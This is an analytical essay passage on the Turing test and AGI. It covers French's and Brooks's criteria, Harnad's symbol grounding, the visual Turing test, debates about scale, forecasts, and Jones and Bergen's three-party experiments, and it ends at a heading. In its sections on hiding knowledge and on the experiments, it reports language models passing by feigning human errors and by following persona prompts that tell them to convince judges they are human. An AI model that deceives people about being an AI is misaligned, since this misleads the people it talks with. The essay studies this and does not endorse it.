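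Language models learn from a much thinner record than the one French imagined. It is mostly writing, but it comes from a vast number of people who have lived human lives. Much of what makes "Flugly" endearing is its resemblance to other words and the settings in which people use them, and text preserves a good deal of that. A judge would have a better chance of exposing a model by asking about sensations that nobody has described. So French's argument no longer shows that a machine without human experience must fail, and researchers would have to measure how close a particular model comes to the polled averages.

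If a model did match those averages, passing the test would also become weaker evidence of intelligence. French believed that passing guaranteed human intelligence partly because he thought only human experience could make it possible. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test*, he himself asked whether a machine that passed by analysing data would be intelligent. He left the question open, but noted that nobody denies that computer chess is chess.

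### Hiding knowledge and making mistakes

In 1950, the challenge was to build a machine that knew enough and wrote well enough to pass for a person. A current model can also give itself away by knowing too much, just as Clay's knowledge of Shakespeare led judges to mistake her for a machine. Hayes and Ford describe how such standards change. Three hundred years ago, European scholars were astonished that Pascal's calculator could do arithmetic. People still admired rapid mental calculation as a talent during the Second World War, but in a Turing test today it would make a player look like a machine.

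Correct reasoning can also give a machine away. Communications of the ACM describes a question by the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and the computer scientist Marco Ragni: if Ann is intelligent, does it follow that she is intelligent or rich, or both? In logic it does, but most people say it doesn't because nothing suggests that Ann is rich, so a machine has to reject a valid inference to look human.

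Ben Bergen, who ran the three-party test with Cameron Jones, told UC San Diego that the Turing test began as a way to ask whether machines could rival human intelligence, but "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness." He says that the models won because they made the kind of mistakes a human would make, not because they displayed knowledge. The scores support this view. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with a persona prompt, which is a set of written instructions about what kind of person to play and how that person writes, and 36 per cent without one. The instructions doubled its win rate, although they can hardly have made it better at mathematics or logic. Some of the skill also came from the people who wrote the instructions, since Bergen suspects that the models are less good at working out how to seem human by themselves.

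A defender of the test can answer that hiding an ability is different from lacking one. A machine may deliberately get a long multiplication wrong, because most people would, but it will look odd if it fails a question that nearly everybody can answer, such as why a child might cry when a balloon floats away. So it needs at least ordinary ability in whatever the judge asks about, as well as skill at imitating human limits. This defence holds only if judges penalise evasion. Otherwise, a machine can play a character who is bored, very young or whimsical, and dodge hard questions without having the ability to answer them. Dodging is riskier in a three-party test, provided that the human player gives proper answers for comparison.

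Critics questioned what the Turing test measures before any machine had passed it. French said in 1990 that it tested for human intelligence in particular, and in 1995, when no program was close to passing, Hayes and Ford objected to what it rewards. Deciding that the test measures humanlikeness just after a machine has passed it could still look like moving the goalposts. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* relates a friend's suggestion that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike in intelligence.

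### Short tests and unrestricted tests

The objection that judges are gullible applies mainly to short tests with casual or restricted questioning. It is much weaker when informed judges have hours and may ask anything, though someone still has to choose good judges. French's objection is stronger against unrestricted tests. Hardly any judge would bring a hundred polled ratings to a five-minute chat, so a machine might pass one without the associations he describes. Judges in an unrestricted test can ask about those associations, and might reject an intelligent machine because it knows nothing about ring fingers.

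Hayes and Ford's objection to deception applies to both the five-minute test and the hours-long one, because the machine wins each by passing as human. It also has to hide superhuman knowledge in both, but this matters more in the short test, where a convincing manner may be enough to win. Over hours of open questions, the machine would also need abilities that it can avoid showing in five minutes.

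## The view that a general intelligence must identify objects as people do, and the objections to it

The Turing test doesn't require a machine to see anything. If a judge asks about a marriage or a parade, the machine can answer from what people have written about them. Some researchers think the test therefore leaves out the ability to identify objects by sight, which came before conversation in the history of life and comes before it in children. If they are right, a machine that could talk about shoes but couldn't pick one out in a cupboard would lack something basic to intelligence.

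### Brooks's four abilities

The best-known statement of this view comes from Rodney Brooks, whose research goals included human-like object identification from early on. Spinney interviewed him for *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* while he headed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. She explains the goal with a cup, which a toddler recognises as a cup even if its shape or size changes. Brooks told her that robots had become good at navigation but that none really understood the objects they encountered outside the lab.

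In a 2008 essay, Brooks listed four basic capabilities that any true AGI would have to possess, and described each by what children can do:

- **Object recognition at two.** A two-year-old who has never seen soccer cleats or suede oxfords still recognises them as shoes.
- **Language at four.** A four-year-old can hold a conversation in a noisy room, cope with unfamiliar accents and unfinished sentences, and work out what a foreigner meant by an ungrammatical one.
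- **Manual dexterity at six.** A six-year-old can tie shoelaces, pick a playing card up off a table, and handle unknown objects in a pocket without seeing them.
- **Social understanding at eight.** An eight-year-old knows that other people may not know what she knows. If she sees her mother put a chocolate bar in a drawer and her brother then takes it, she realises that her mother still thinks it is there.

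Brooks chose these four abilities because they might have been the foundation from which higher human intelligence evolved. Our ancestors had to recognise and handle things long before anybody did algebra, so human reasoning plausibly uses those older abilities. But engineers need not follow the order in which human intelligence evolved. Language models can now solve olympiad problems, while no robot has the general dexterity of a six-year-old. Someone who agrees with Brooks can reply that such models are not yet generally intelligent. But the criterion then needs support beyond the evolutionary argument, because the dispute is about whether a machine could become intelligent by another route.

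### Competence at two years old

Brooks repeated the four goals in 2018, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, and this time refused to attach a test to them. He thinks competitions lead researchers to game the rules, and gives the Turing test as an example. He wants people who have spent a long time with both the system and children of the right age to judge whether the system's competence is similar to the children's. A high score on a set of photographs would therefore not satisfy him. However, two informed people may disagree about a machine, and he offers no procedure for settling the disagreement.

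He also said that a two-year-old connects what things look like with what they are for, and so recognises a chair with the wrong number of legs, or one made of a strange material, or one meant for a doll. She can also see that a rock would do as a seat, or look for a better place with something to lean against. He added that she learns from single examples, so after seeing one drawing of a giraffe, or one stuffed toy, she will recognise giraffes in photographs, in films and at the zoo.

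Brooks tried this during a public talk. He invited a two-year-old girl on stage and held up a key she had never seen. She looked puzzled and said "a key", with some scorn. This is an easy case, since most keys look alike. Brooks also claims that a child can recognise a chair that shares no visual features with any she has seen. That is probably too strong, because nearly all chairs have a raised and roughly level surface. The rock is a better example. A machine could learn to label pictures of chairs "chair" without any idea of sitting, but the correct label for the rock is "rock", and nobody could learn from that label that they can sit on it.

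In an earlier part of the same series, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, Brooks argues that labelling images is only part of seeing. He describes a vision system for cars that mistook a stop sign for a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign after someone stuck a few pieces of black and white tape on it. People would rarely make this mistake, if only because stop signs are red.

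But machines can't easily see that something is red, because the light that reaches a camera from a red object changes with the lighting, and the pixels that show the object may not be red. People correct for this without noticing, by taking account of shadows, neighbouring colours and what they know about the object. Brooks described this ability, called colour constancy, as one of perhaps a hundred such tricks, and he doubted that networks trained on labelled pictures would acquire it by chance. He also saw a practical need for it, because if an old man who can't remember a word tells his care robot to fetch "That red one, over there!", the robot has to identify the object he would call red.

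Brooks calls his four abilities crucial for an AGI, but says that a machine with all of them would have come only a small part of the way to human-level intelligence.

Brooks's more recent comments don't settle whether current models meet the first goal. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he says that learning from large data sets has spectacularly transformed image labelling. He adds that the designers of these systems built in structure modelled on animal vision, so that a network recognises a cat in the lower left of a picture just as it does one near the top. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he complains instead about robots that can't do what small children do, such as finding their way around a cluttered house on a first visit and opening doors with unfamiliar handles. In the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he still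 expected that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030 and that no robot before 2050 would understand people as a six-year-old does.

Neither that post nor *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, from August 2026, assesses whether machines have matched the object recognition of a two-year-old. The latter notes only that neural networks took over image labelling in 2012. His complaints are now mostly about hands, houses and lasting memory. He may see recognition as less of an obstacle than he used to, but because he distinguishes labelling from perceiving, he could also still consider the goal unmet.

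### Harnad's argument from meaning

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave a reason for including the senses that doesn't depend on evolution. In 1990, he asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, and called this the symbol grounding problem. He compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up each word leads only to other Chinese words, so the learner never gets to the things the words stand for.

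Harnad's solution was that some words must get their meaning from an ability to pick out the things they name, and the rest can be defined in terms of those. For example, somebody who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, will recognise a zebra the first time one appears. If this is right, everything a speaker means depends on identifying objects, including talk about justice or prime numbers, which are many definitions away from anything visible.

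He concluded that a typed conversation was too narrow a test and proposed the Total Turing Test. To pass, a robot must do everything a person can do with objects as well as words, so that people can't tell its performance from a person's. A judge could hand the robot the tipped teapot, ask what the object is, and then ask for a cup of tea.

Harnad also thought that this test escaped Searle's Chinese room, because a robot must turn light into signals, which nobody can do by following rules for symbols. Searle had already answered a similar proposal by imagining a camera that feeds the room more symbols, which the person inside doesn't understand either. Harnad replied that the person would then be doing only part of what the robot does, so the person's ignorance shows nothing about the whole robot. This seems a fair reply to Searle's example, but it doesn't show that the whole robot would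 understand anything.

Turing had considered something similar in 1948. As Brooks recounts, he wrote that a sure way to build an intelligent machine would be to replace a man's parts with machinery one by one and let the result roam the countryside, but he judged this too hard at the time. In his 1950 paper, he suggested a possible way to train a machine, which was to give it good sense organs and teach it English by pointing things out and naming them, but he kept the test itself as a typed conversation.

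Harnad suspected that a machine would need the abilities tested by his total test even to pass the ordinary one. Language models are strong evidence against this. Brooks admits that they became proficient without the grounding in experience that everyone had expected them to need. A supporter of Harnad can say that the models get their meanings from the millions of people who wrote the training text, many of whom had seen the things they wrote about. But this changes the claim. If a machine can converse well without grounding, grounding no longer explains what the machine can say, only whether it understands what it says, and an examiner has no obvious way to test for that.

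Many current models also learn from pictures paired with words, which gives them something like the link between "horse" and horses that Harnad asked for. But they can't touch a horse or feel its weight. Whether pictures are enough depends on how much of a word's meaning comes from handling things, which the dictionary example doesn't establish.

### The visual Turing test

Harnad's test needs a robot and has no fixed list of tasks. *Visual Turing test for computer vision systems* (Geman, Geman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a much narrower test of sight alone. Researchers usually scored vision systems by how accurately they detected and located objects, but people can also describe a scene and tell a story about it. Stuart Geman, a mathematician at Brown, told Brown University (2015) that after impressive advances in the field, it might be time to "raise the bar".

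A program that Geman and colleagues call a query engine proposes a yes-or-no question about a photograph. A human operator gives the correct answer or rejects the question as ambiguous, and the engine uses the answer to choose its next question. The vision system then answers these questions one at a time and receives the correct answer after each. The first questions might establish that exactly one person is in some part of a street scene, and later ones might cover what the person is doing and then how the person relates to a nearby car.

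Earlier answers can give away later ones. A system that has learnt there is a person in the street can answer that the person is wearing clothes without using the picture. To prevent this, the engine selects only questions for which yes and no are about equally likely, given all the earlier answers. It learns these likelihoods from pictures that people have already annotated. The Brown Daily Herald's *Brothers explore future of visual Turing tests* (2015) reports that there are thousands of these pictures.

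Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 annotated pictures fit all the answers so far, and that each shows one person in the marked area. The person is clothed in 1,990 of the pictures, so the engine doesn't ask about clothing, because "yes" would be right 99.5 per cent of the time. The person is carrying something in 980 of the 2,000, or 49 per cent, so the engine can ask about that. A system that ignores the picture will get about half of such questions right. Over 20 questions, it has about a 2 per cent chance of getting 15 or more right.

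Long series are hard to produce in this way. Each question roughly halves the number of matching pictures, so only about two of 2,000 pictures remain after ten questions, far too few to estimate how likely the next answer is. The engine can go further only by assuming that some earlier answers don't affect the next one, for example that the colour of a parked car has no bearing on whether somebody across the street is carrying a bag.

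According to *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research*, many researchers who combine images and language see their work as a step toward a visual Turing test. The test has no human competitor and no judge to fool, so unlike Turing's game, it doesn't reward deception. It also differs from open-ended object identification, because a question such as "Is there a bicycle?" supplies the word and the machine only has to check it against the picture. A system could do well on the test without being able to name a tipped teapot unprompted or see that a rock would make a seat.

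### Blind people

The most obvious objection to making object recognition a criterion is that blind people are fully intelligent. This refutes the criterion if identifying objects by sight is meant to be necessary for general intelligence, but not if it is meant to be sufficient, because the criterion would then apply only to those who can do it.

A defender can weaken the requirement by letting a general intelligence identify objects by any sense. A blind person recognises a key by touch, much as Brooks's six-year-old handles things in a pocket. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, understood her first word when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Her case counts against requiring vision but fits Harnad's account well, since she got the word's meaning from the thing it named.

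People with visual agnosia are a harder case for the view that intelligence requires sight, because their eyes work. After a brain injury, they may be able to describe the lines and colours of a glove but not say what it is, and many still converse and reason well. But most had years of normal vision before the injury, so their cases, like Stephen Hawking's loss of movement, leave open whether intelligence could have developed without the lost ability. People born blind show that it can develop without sight, though nobody has shown that it can develop in a person without any senses.

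These cases also affect how to interpret a machine's failure. A model that takes only text is in some respects like a person who can't see, so its inability to identify a shoe is weak evidence about its intelligence. A model that receives a clear photograph of a shoe and calls it a loaf of bread has the information but has failed to interpret it. A defender of the criterion could reasonably apply it only to machines that can receive pictures.

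### Pigeons and separate modules

Pigeons can learn to sort pictures into kinds, so this ability is not sufficient for general intelligence. In 1964, the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that they had trained pigeons to peck when a photograph contained a person, whether clothed or naked, near or far, and to hold back when it did not. The birds also did well on photographs they had never seen. This does not count against the claim that the ability is necessary, since an animal can have one of the abilities that general intelligence requires and lack the others.

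Sorting pictures into two piles takes much less than the ability Brooks describes in a child, who can name hundreds of kinds of things and knows what many of them are for. Pigeons still weaken his evolutionary argument a little, because if birds can recognise kinds of objects but never developed anything like human reasoning, recognition can be at most part of the foundation he has in mind.

Object recognition may also be a separate module, which a narrow system could master by itself. The networks that took over image labelling in 2012 could sort photographs into a thousand categories and do nothing else. This objection, too, shows that recognition is not sufficient for general intelligence, at least when the machine chooses from a list, but recognition could still be necessary. If recognition is a separate module, however, a machine that reasons well and recognises objects badly may need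 only that one component, and we could infer little from its failure about its other abilities.

How much this matters depends on how separate the module is. A person who identifies a pot from its base, or sees that a rock could be used as a seat, uses knowledge about pouring, weight and human bodies that is not in the image. A module that did this well would have to contain much of that knowledge or get it from the rest of the system. Even so, a machine that names things well may be weak in other parts of vision. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that most of the leading models tested scored below the average three-year-old on basic visual tasks such as following a line through a maze.

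### Whether requiring a body is a human bias

The last objection is that anyone who requires eyes and hands mistakes the human way of being intelligent for the only one. It applies to some of these proposals more than others. Brooks distinguishes being situated, or responding to the world here and now instead of to abstract descriptions, from being embodied, or having a body whose actions affect what it senses. A robotic face that watches people and talks to them is situated but hardly embodied. Harnad's test requires both. A model can name the objects in an uploaded photograph without being either, so someone can accept object identification as a criterion and reject any requirement for a body.

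The objection still has some force against requiring a general intelligence to identify the same objects as people. A machine that operated entirely on computer networks might be very good at recognising patterns of traffic and never need to recognise shoes. Brooks allows that intelligent beings might live in cyberspace. In his 2018 essays, he wants human-like perception partly because the machines he imagines have to work with people, as a care robot does. That is a good reason to give a care robot human-like perception, but it doesn't show that every general intelligence needs it.

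Whether AGI requires object identification depends on what AGI means. If it means a machine with roughly the breadth of a human mind, the machine needs most of the abilities that make up that breadth, but not object identification in particular. Knowing what things are is one of those abilities, but so is recognising a tune or the smell of burning toast, and a person who lacks one of them is still generally intelligent. If AGI means any intelligence that can solve a wide range of problems, neither Brooks's evolutionary argument nor Harnad's dictionary argument shows that it must recognise objects such as shoes.

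A test's bias toward human abilities matters less if passing is treated as sufficient for general intelligence rather than necessary. The Total Turing Test would wrongly reject many machines, including any intelligent program without a robot body. But a machine that passed would have shown it can do whatever people do with words, objects and each other, so it would be hard to name a human ability it lacked.

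## Who expects larger models to pass, and who does not

Turing expected a fairly small machine to play the imitation game well. He wrote that he would be surprised if satisfactory play took more than 10^9 binary digits of storage, "at any rate against a blind man". Estimates of the brain's capacity at the time ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, and he favoured the lower values. He thought that only a very small fraction was used for the higher types of thinking and that most of the rest probably held visual impressions. If the human player is blind, a judge can't expect to tell the players apart by asking what things look like, so the machine could do without most of those impressions. He put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 binary digits, twice what he allowed the machine.

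Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up

405 × 10^9 × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10^12 bits

or about 6,500 times Turing's figure, though still within the range he quoted for the brain. This doesn't show that he was wrong, because a smaller model might play as well. A store of 10^9 bits would hold about 62 million parameters, roughly half as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Nobody is known to have built a model that small that passes.

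Turing thought the main problem was programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if they discarded nothing. Working every day, they would write about 1.1 × 10^9 digits, filling the machine's whole store by hand. Turing wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a simple program like a child's mind and then educating it. Language models resemble this plan in that their builders write a fairly short program and training supplies most of the rest.

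### The case for scale

Turing did not predict that making a machine larger would be enough. People who expect this usually start from scaling laws, which describe a smooth fall in prediction error as models grow. They also argue that a model can't keep getting better at predicting what people write without learning much of what they know. For example, a model that has learnt only grammar will spread probability over hundreds of words when completing the sentence "She had left the chocolate on the dashboard all afternoon, so when she opened the wrapper it was". To give "melted" or "soft" a high probability, it needs something that reflects the fact that the sun heats a parked car and that heat melts chocolate.

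A Turing test transcript is also text. If a model perfectly predicted the probability of each reply a person might give, a judge could not distinguish replies sampled from the model from a person's. No real model is perfect, so whether one passes depends on how much error judges fail to notice.

The computer scientist Alex Dimakis wrote in posts of 17 May 2022, which The Next Web reproduced, that recent papers on large models such as GPT-3 were leading him to think that maybe "Scale is all you need", possibly even for general intelligence. The model would convert everything into tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that it processes, and predict the next one. But he preferred to avoid the term AGI and named a clearer goal, passing a ten-minute Turing test. He was fairly confident that scale and existing methods alone could achieve this, and said he would call it human-level intelligence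 "at the short timescale".

The Next Web replied that the idea that scale is enough was still only an assumption, and compared it to monkeys typing at random until they produce Shakespeare. The comparison is poor because training adjusts a model to reduce its prediction errors, while a monkey's typing never improves. Calling the idea an assumption is fairer, since scaling laws predict error on text, not general intelligence.

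### The case against scale

In 2022, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated scale on Aaronson's blog, including whether each new GPT would avoid the blunders that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had found in the one before. The blogger Scott Alexander expected that it would, but Pinker doubted it. His reason, which he credited to Marcus and Davis, was that these systems lack a world model, an internal representation of things and how they affect one another, and that enormous training sets can at best compensate for this.

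If they are right, a model may complete the sentence about chocolate correctly because it has processed many similar ones, but get it wrong when the car is parked in a cold store. This is a better argument against larger models reaching AGI than against their passing a Turing test. A large enough training set might compensate for this defect in nearly every conversation a judge thinks of starting, and the model would then pass.

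Pinker also pointed out that GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words of training text, which he equated to 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children are pretty good at language after three years. Children also need people and surroundings, since the hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television. He took this as evidence that human minds don't work like GPT-3. He treated the engineering question of what such a machine can do as separate, because an aeroplane can fly without working like a bird. Slow learning is a reason to expect a machine to fail only if its builders run out of text or money before it has learnt enough.

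On the engineering question, he objected that people use language mainly to express and perceive intentions, which GPT-3 had no means of representing. He added that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles except to show how well it could imitate them. People now use language models for both every day, so this practical evidence no longer holds, though a model could write useful email without representing intentions as people do.

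Pinker's most general objection was that "general intelligence" is meaningless. He defined intelligence roughly as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and nobody should care whether the best driving system is also a good babysitter. This objection works against the idea of a machine that can solve any problem, but less well against AGI defined as intelligence of human breadth and depth, since people can drive and look after babies without being able to solve every problem. Pinker conceded that the models had proved his intuitions wrong about what very large networks could do, but he denied that this put them on a path to omniscience.

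Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects mainly to relying on text. He argued in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approach human intelligence, because most of what people know about the physical world is not in words. He wants machines to learn how the world changes by making predictions from video and other sensory data. His claim is about intelligence, so a language model could pass a typed test without contradicting him.

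Marcus was willing to bet on his doubts and offered Elon Musk a wager on AGI. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the offer, and other experts increased it to $500,000 (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). The wager depended on tasks rather than conversation. One task required the machine to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature, written in ordinary language, into a symbolic form that a program could verify. The machine could not pass this task by winning over a human judge. Musk had not replied when Marcus and Wadhwa wrote.

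### The AAAI survey

Many researchers share these doubts about AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field, and 76 per cent of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (AAAI, 2025).

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the question as being about large language models. The question actually covers every current approach, so a researcher who answers "unlikely" is rejecting more than language models. But it concerns only scaling up, so a researcher who expects AGI from larger models combined with a new training method could also answer "unlikely".

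The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two thirds gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 per cent a corporate research environment. Respondents could choose which themes to answer questions on, so it is uncertain how many people the 76 per cent is based on. Live Science applied it to all 475. Slightly over 55 per cent chose reasoning and 31 per cent chose embodied AI. If as many people answered the AGI questions as chose reasoning, about 260 answered and about 200 of them were doubtful. People with strong views may also have been more likely to answer.

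Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority of AAAI members surveyed said neural networks alone would not be enough to match human intelligence. Most thought machines would also need to rely heavily on symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs apply explicit rules to explicit facts. Of AAAI's respondents, 62 per cent thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires.

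All these figures concern general intelligence or human-level reasoning, so a respondent could expect language models to pass every Turing test and still belong to the 76 per cent. AAAI prepared the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so the answers reflect what researchers thought of the models available then.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass a test, although their rules describe the purpose as finding out whether a machine has human-level intelligence. The stake in Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), *By 2029 no computer*, is $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a life among other people, and he doubted that a computer could fake these under long questioning.

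According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts' summary of his book, Kurzweil expected computers to pass by the end of the 2020s because engineers would have the hardware and software to emulate human intelligence fully. He based this on progress in brain scanning, whose resolution he said was doubling every year, and he expected models of the brain to follow soon after the scans. He was not relying on language models getting larger, so if one wins the bet for him, he will have been right about the date but mostly wrong about the method.

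Besides the two-hour interviews and the ranking rule, *A Wager on the Turing Test* has several rules that affect how hard it is for the computer to pass:

- Each session has at least three rounds of interviews, which makes 72 hours or more. The rules don't say how many rounds the computer must win.
- The computer and the human players may all invent life histories, so a judge can't expose the machine just by showing that its childhood is fictional.
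- The human players may not enhance their intelligence with machines, including an external computer. In 2002 this seemed to be aimed at distant technology, but now it would stop a player from consulting a chatbot.
- A committee of three settles the detailed procedure. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat, and the third member should hold a middle position.

Any committee member can call for a session before the final one in 2029 by raising the money for it. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, need not hold more than two of these early sessions. Kurzweil can therefore win early, but Kapor has to wait until the end of 2029.

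In 2014, the organisers of the London contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, but Kurzweil did not try to collect on his bet. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript of his own conversation with it, and predicted a long period of dubious claims.

The bet was still open in October 2025, when 525 forecasters on the site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?*, Barnett, 2020). A play-money market reproduced in Mantic's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* had given him 60 per cent in July. That market pays out only on an announcement by the Long Now Foundation, so some traders may have allowed for the chance that a capable machine exists but nobody runs the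 test properly.

### Metaculus questions on tests and on AGI

Metaculus also asks for dates. One question covers only a long, informed, adversarial Turing test. Two others are about AGI and include a Turing test among their requirements. One is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020). The other omits the word "weakly" and has harder conditions, some of which Longterm Wiki reproduces.

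| What forecasters date | Turing test required | Other requirements | Median in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weakly general AI system | One good enough for the Loebner Prize's silver award | Pronoun puzzles like Winograd's, a school mathematics exam and an old video game | 17 October 2027 |
| A pass in a long, informed, adversarial test | At least two hours, with judges and human players who know how AI systems fail | None | 10 May 2029 |
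| A general AI system | Two hours, adversarial, with pictures and sound as well as text | General robotic abilities and expert knowledge of many fields | June 2033 |

For the last question, the judges must ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the human players, and one well-designed demonstration is enough. Players can send pictures, so a judge could photograph the tipped teapot and ask what it is. This version therefore tests some object identification as well as conversation. A machine that passed would still need the robotic abilities to count as general.

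In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on AGI gave 23 August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. Over the previous nine months, the date for the easier goal had moved about ten months later and the date for the harder one eight months earlier.

These forecasts are hard to reconcile. The median of 10 May 2029 implies about even odds that a long, informed test will be passed by that day, yet a larger group gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning his bet by the end of that year. His bet has the stricter pass mark, though it doesn't require judges to know how AI systems fail. On another Metaculus question, 41 forecasters estimated that somebody would develop an AGI system 16 months after a pass in the silver test, but the table's dates for the weakly general and general systems are more than five years apart. Different groups answered these questions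 and may have meant different things by AGI, so no single date shows what forecasters in general expect.

### Forecasts that have come due

Turing's forecast that interrogators would go wrong at least 30 per cent of the time by about 2000 did not come true on time. They went wrong only 13 per cent of the time in the 1991 Loebner contest, and no program is known to have reached 30 per cent by the end of the century. Eugene Goostman reached it in 2014, according to the London organisers. GPT-4.5 exceeded it about 25 years after Turing's date, with a 73 per cent win rate in a harder form of the test. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, but others still contradict them.

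Dimakis's forecast has done better, but it needs some interpretation. He gave no deadline and specified ten minutes, whereas most experimenters have used Turing's figure of five. He also said "scale and existing methods alone". Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, already existed when he wrote, so a pass by a post-trained model would support his forecast. It would be weaker evidence for scale by itself, particularly if the model also needed a persona prompt.

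## Whether language models have passed the Turing test

Language models have passed a three-party Turing test in which members of the public questioned them for five or fifteen minutes. The models had to be told what kind of person to play, and did much worse without those instructions. One possible objection is that this was easier than the real test, because the judges were not experts and had little time.

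### Two-party tests and earlier failures

An online game called Human or Not tested language models in 2023. Each player chatted with a partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a machine. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi et al., 2026) reports that more than 1.5 million people had over 10 million of these conversations in the first month. Players had to take strict turns and keep their messages short. The bots had backstories, used slang, made deliberate mistakes and sometimes left mid-game.

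Players correctly judged whether their partner was a person or a bot 68 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent of the time when the partner was a bot. The bots therefore passed as human in 40 per cent of their games, below a pass mark of 50 per cent. They also did worse than real people, whom players must have recognised more than 68 per cent of the time, since the overall figure averages games with bots and games with people.

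GPT-4 came closer to passing. Wellyanto and colleagues report that in one set of two-party games, judges took GPT-4 for a human 49.7 per cent of the time with its best prompt, compared with 66 per cent for real people. In a later experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time and the newer GPT-4o 77 per cent of the time. GPT-4's 54 per cent is a pass if the threshold is 50 per cent, but probably not if the threshold is the rate at which judges recognise real people as human.

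Machines did worse in three-party games. Jones and Bergen say that judges in earlier three-party tests correctly identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. One of those tests followed Turing's paper unusually closely, with no time limit and with benchmark games in which men imitated women. All but one of the participants correctly identified the machine, GPT-4 Turbo.

### The five-minute experiments

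Jones and Bergen released their own three-party results in March 2025 and published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. They tested one group of 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, who took part for course credit, and another of 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human player. The judge saw the two conversations side by side, wrote first in each, and could send one message of up to 300 characters at a time. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, because instant replies would have revealed the machine. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and had 8 messages. They later treat 8 as the number of messages in each of the two conversations,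 so a typical judge sent each player only about four messages before deciding.

All the language models received background information, including recent news and facts the human players would know, such as which psychology courses were running. The plain prompt added little except that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. With the persona prompt, the model also had to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study. They therefore entered the strongest combinations of prompt and model they knew of, but measured win rates in new games, so a lucky result in the preliminary study could not inflate the win rates.

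| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, plain prompt | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) | 23% |
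| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) | 21% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, and Llama did so only among the Prolific participants. Jones and Bergen argue that this dependence on the persona does not undermine the pass. They point out that ELIZA also follows instructions someone wrote, and that a language model with no instructions would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to adopt the persona without a prompt. Their argument seems right as far as passing goes, since Turing let programmers prepare the machine however they liked.

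Jones and Bergen also argue that although a machine may lose for superficial reasons, slang and loose grammar alone couldn't have won the games, because the machine has to look more human than the real person beside it. This argument is only partly convincing, because nobody coached the human players on how to seem human. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

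It could be argued that GPT-4.5 failed to be indistinguishable from real people, since judges picked it as the human so much more often. Jones and Bergen reply that real people also differ in how human they seem, so one of any two people would probably be picked more often. On their account, judges compare each player with their own ideas of how people and machines behave, and GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a person better than most people did. If so, its advantage could disappear once judges learn to associate its manner with machines.

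### What the judges asked

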